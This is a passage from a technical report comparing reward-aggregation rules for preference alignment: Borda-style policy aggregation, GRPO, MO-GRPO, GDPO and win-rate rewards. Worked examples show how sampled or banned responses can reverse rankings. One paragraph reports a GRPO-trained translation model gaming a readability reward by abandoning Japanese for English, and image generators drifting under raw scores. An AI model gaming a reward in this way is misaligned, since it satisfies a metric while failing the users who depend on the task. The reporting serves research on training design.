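This approaches the average as $\alpha$ nears zero and the lowest reward as $\alpha$ becomes very negative. Srewa and colleagues use a modified version that gives each group a separate weight, which is larger if the group's past rewards were low. If two groups have running averages of 0.9 and 0.8, their weights are about 0.27 and 0.73. When the groups' rewards are nearly equal, the system takes a plain average. In tests on three small language models, this method improved the worst-off group's result by up to 28 per cent compared with averaging. It usually gave better overall results than optimising the lowest reward. But a group's weight depends on its rewards from earlier prompts,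 so the combined score of the same output can change during training even if no group's preferences do.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* measures each group's result against the best lottery available to that group. This benchmark depends on the menu, because banning a group's favourite response lowers the best result the group could have had.

*Welfarist Control Design* (2026) warns engineers about scaling costs by the available options. In its example, two agents have costs of 2 and 4 under option $x$, 4 and 2 under $y$, and 3 each under $z$. Dividing each agent's costs by their range gives $x$ and $y$ a total of 3 each. If the costs of $z$ change to 1 and 8, the ranges grow from 2 and 2 to 3 and 6. The totals become about 1.33 for $x$ and 1.67 for $y$, so $x$ wins. The paper treats this as a reason to require IIA, by which it means binary IIA. Arrow's own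 condition allows the result to change because $z$ is on the menu.

### Comparing a policy with every feasible policy

Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, avoid choosing a scale by asking how many other policies each person would like less. A policy here is any way of choosing actions, possibly at random, and each person $i$ has their own reward function. Let $J_i(\pi)$ be the average reward that policy $\pi$ earns for that person. The policy's Borda score is

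$$\text{Borda}(\pi) = \sum_i \frac{\mathrm{vol}\{\pi' : J_i(\pi') \le J_i(\pi)\}}{\mathrm{vol}\{\text{all feasible } \pi'\}}.$$

There are infinitely many policies, so the formula measures volume instead of counting them. Each policy is a point whose coordinates give how often it takes each action in each situation. Rescaling someone's rewards doesn't change which policies they prefer, so it doesn't change the score.

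In ordinary reward-model training, a response's Borda score depends on which responses developers sampled. Here each policy is compared with all feasible policies, evenly weighted, but removing an action still changes that set. If a policy in Hana, Ivo and Jun's choice is a lottery over $x$, $y$ and $z$, always choosing $y$ is better than 90 per cent of policies for Hana and Ivo and better than all the others for Jun. It therefore scores 2.8, while always choosing $x$ scores 2. (The highest-scoring policy chooses $y$ about 91 per cent of the time and $x$ the rest.) Without $z$, always choosing $x$ still scores 2, but always choosing $y$ scores 1. Alamdari and colleagues don't give this example, but it follows from their definition, and the reversal is the same as under the menu-contingent rule.

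They also propose choosing the policy that does best for whoever ranks it lowest, which they call max-quantile fairness. They prove that there is always a policy that every person finds at least as good as about 37 per cent ($1/e$) of the feasible policies. The proof uses the centre of mass of the space of policies. By Grünbaum's theorem, any flat cut through the centre of mass of a convex shape leaves at least $1/e$ of the volume on each side, and each person's preferences make such a cut.

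In one experiment, five agents each cared about a different warehouse, and an inspector could visit only one at a time. Maximising the sum of rewards gave very unequal results, with a Gini index (a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone gets the same) of 0.44. Borda's rule and the max-quantile rule both scored about 0.02. However, the researchers had drawn the scales of the agents' rewards at random and didn't test a sum of rewards rescaled from 0 to 1, so the experiment shows the danger of arbitrary scales more clearly than the advantage of ranking policies. The environment also had only 243 possible states, and the researchers used 500,000 random policies to estimate the rankings. A language model can produce far too many responses for this approach to work without major changes.

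### Scoring responses against each other

Many developers now train language models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek's R1-Zero. For each prompt, the model writes a group of $G$ responses, each of which receives a reward. GRPO then standardises the rewards:

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

The result, called the response's *advantage*, is positive if the reward is above the group's average. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The same response can therefore have a positive advantage in one group and a negative one in another.

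Vojnovic and Yun (2025) show in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* how the effect of GRPO's reward normalization depends on group size. In a group of two, the better response gets $+1$ and the worse one $-1$, however close their rewards were. In a very large group, the standard deviation of the group's rewards approaches the standard deviation of rewards across the model's current outputs.

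With a single reward, standardising can't reverse the order of two responses, because it subtracts the same mean from every reward in the group and divides by the same standard deviation, but it can change the gap between them. Adding Hana, Ivo and Jun's utilities gives rewards of 2 for $x$, 2.8 for $y$ and 0.5 for $z$. If the model samples only $x$ and $y$, their advantages are $-1$ and $+1$. If it also samples $z$, the advantages of $x$ and $y$ are about 0.24 and 1.08, so $y$ is still ahead but the gap is less than half as large.

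### Adding before or after standardising

Developers often have several rewards, such as one for a correct answer and another for a suitable length. They usually add these up and apply GRPO to the total. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) showed that the rewards that vary most then dominate training. In one experiment on translation into Japanese, a model trained with GRPO on rewards for accuracy and readability learned to avoid difficult Japanese words. It eventually stopped using Japanese characters altogether, and one of its English outputs scored 0.99 for readability.

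Their solution is to standardise each reward separately within the group and then add the results:

$$A_j = \sum_{i} \frac{r_{i,j} - \text{mean}_j(r_{i,j})}{\text{std}_j(r_{i,j})}.$$

If the rewards are uncorrelated, each then has the same correlation with the final advantage. Rescaling any one reward makes no difference. An independent judge model preferred the resulting translations to the untrained model's more often than it preferred GRPO's translations to the untrained model's.

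*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for another reason. Suppose one of two responses earns nothing and the other satisfies one or both of two goals. Adding the rewards and then standardising gives the better response the same advantage whether it satisfies one goal or both, whereas standardising each reward first gives it twice as much for satisfying both. GDPO then standardises the totals again across the whole training batch, which doesn't change the order within a group. It outperformed GRPO on tool use, mathematics and coding, with up to 6.3 per cent higher accuracy on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition.

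The rewards in these experiments represent goals, but the same formulas could combine people's rewards. For Hana, Ivo and Jun, the two methods give these advantages:

| Method | Sampled responses | $x$ | $y$ | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add, then standardise (GRPO) | $x$, $y$ | −1 | +1 | – |
| Add, then standardise (GRPO) | $x$, $y$, $z$ | 0.24 | 1.08 | −1.33 |
| Standardise, then add (GDPO) | $x$, $y$ | +1 | −1 | – |
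| Standardise, then add (GDPO) | $x$, $y$, $z$ | 0.41 | 2.41 | −2.82 |

(These figures divide by $G$ when computing the standard deviation. Liu and colleagues divide by $G-1$, which makes the advantages smaller but leaves their order the same.)

GDPO favours $x$ if the group contains only $x$ and $y$, but it favours $y$ if the group also contains $z$. With two responses, each person's standardised rewards are $+1$ and $-1$, so adding them up amounts to a majority vote. With $z$ in the group, the standardised rewards also reflect that Hana and Ivo only slightly prefer $x$ to $y$.

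This is the same reversal as under menu-contingent utilitarianism, with the sampled group as the menu. Neither the GDPO paper nor the MO-GRPO paper draws this connection, which is an inference from the formulas. The rules aren't identical, because GDPO equalises the spread of each person's rewards instead of their range. Peitler and Schlag's relaxed conditions rule out equalising the spread.

GRPO's ranking of $x$ and $y$ doesn't depend on whether the model samples $z$, but it does depend on the scales of the three people's rewards. If Jun's rewards ran from 0 to 0.1 instead of 0 to 1, the totals would be 2 for $x$ and 1.9 for $y$, and GRPO would favour $x$ whether or not $z$ was in the group. GDPO would give the same advantages as before. Developers who don't trust the scales of their rewards therefore have a reason to use GDPO, but the scale it creates depends on which responses the model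 samples.

Training also changes what the model samples. GDPO makes $z$ rarer because it has the lowest advantage, so more groups contain only $x$ and $y$, and those groups favour $x$. In very large groups where $x$ and $y$ are equally common, $y$ has the higher advantage until $z$ falls below about 0.8 per cent of samples, after which $x$ does. A training run could therefore push the model towards $y$ at first and towards $x$ later, even though nobody had banned $z$ or changed their preferences. The extent of this shift would depend on the group size and the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

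With groups of two responses, training on people's separately standardised rewards closely resembles the self-play used to approach a maximal lottery. A response's expected advantage is then proportional to its average majority margin over the model's current outputs. Vojnovic and Yun note a similar link to Nash learning for a single reward.

### Win rates as rewards

Another way to avoid a fixed scale is to reward each output for the share of the sampled group it beats. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) does this for an image generator. To find out why this made training more stable, the researchers kept an existing reward model that scores each image separately, compared those scores in pairs, and used each image's win rate as its reward. Training directly on the scores had pushed the generator towards a dark style, and training on win rates greatly reduced this drift.

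When the win rates come from scores like these, a third image can't reverse the order of two others, because the image with the higher score beats everything the other one beats. But the win rates discard the size of the gaps between scores, which may be why the image model gained less from exaggerating one feature.

Win rates from a preference model trained on many people's comparisons can rank two outputs differently depending on what else is in the sampled group, because they are narrow Borda scores, computed over that group. In the colour example, blue gets a larger reward than red when the group contains only those two, but red gets the larger reward when the group also contains green.

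### A filter added after training

Suppose a company trains an assistant while $x$, $y$ and $z$ are all allowed, and then adds a filter that blocks $z$. The effect depends on whether the company retrains the model. The table shows which of $x$ and $y$ each method favours. For the pooled reward model, $z$ makes up half of the original comparison pool. For the other two methods, the rewards are the three people's original utilities, and each group contains every allowed response once.

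| Training method | Before the filter | $z$ blocked, no retraining | Retrained without $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | $y$ | $y$ | $x$ |
| Separate rewards, GRPO | $y$ | $y$ | $y$ |
| Separate rewards, GDPO | $y$ | $y$ | $x$ |

In the middle column, the filter doesn't change the scores or the language model, so $x$ and $y$ keep their order, which still reflects opinions about $z$.

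A pooled reward model changes its order only if the company removes $z$ from the comparisons too. Two of the three people prefer $x$ to $y$, so $x$ wins once $z$ is gone. If the company retrains on its old comparisons, perhaps to save money, $y$ stays ahead. Under the formula in Halpern and colleagues' survey, a higher score means only that training has raised a response's probability by a larger factor, so the assistant could still give $x$ more often than $y$ if the starting model strongly favoured $x$.

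No direct test of this case turned up, although one may exist, so the table is a prediction from the formulas. The closest evidence is the colour experiment in *Jackpot!*, where conventional training without green gave blue instead of red. This result supports the last column for pooled reward models, but the experiment did not test a filter added to a finished model or compare GRPO with GDPO.

With GDPO, the company can ban $z$ during retraining in two ways that both stop the assistant from recommending it but lead the assistant to favour different remaining responses. If the model can never generate $z$, the groups contain only $x$ and $y$, and $x$ wins. If the company instead lets the model generate $z$ but sets everyone's reward for it to 0, then in a group of all three, $y$ has an advantage of about 2.60 and $x$ about 0.92.
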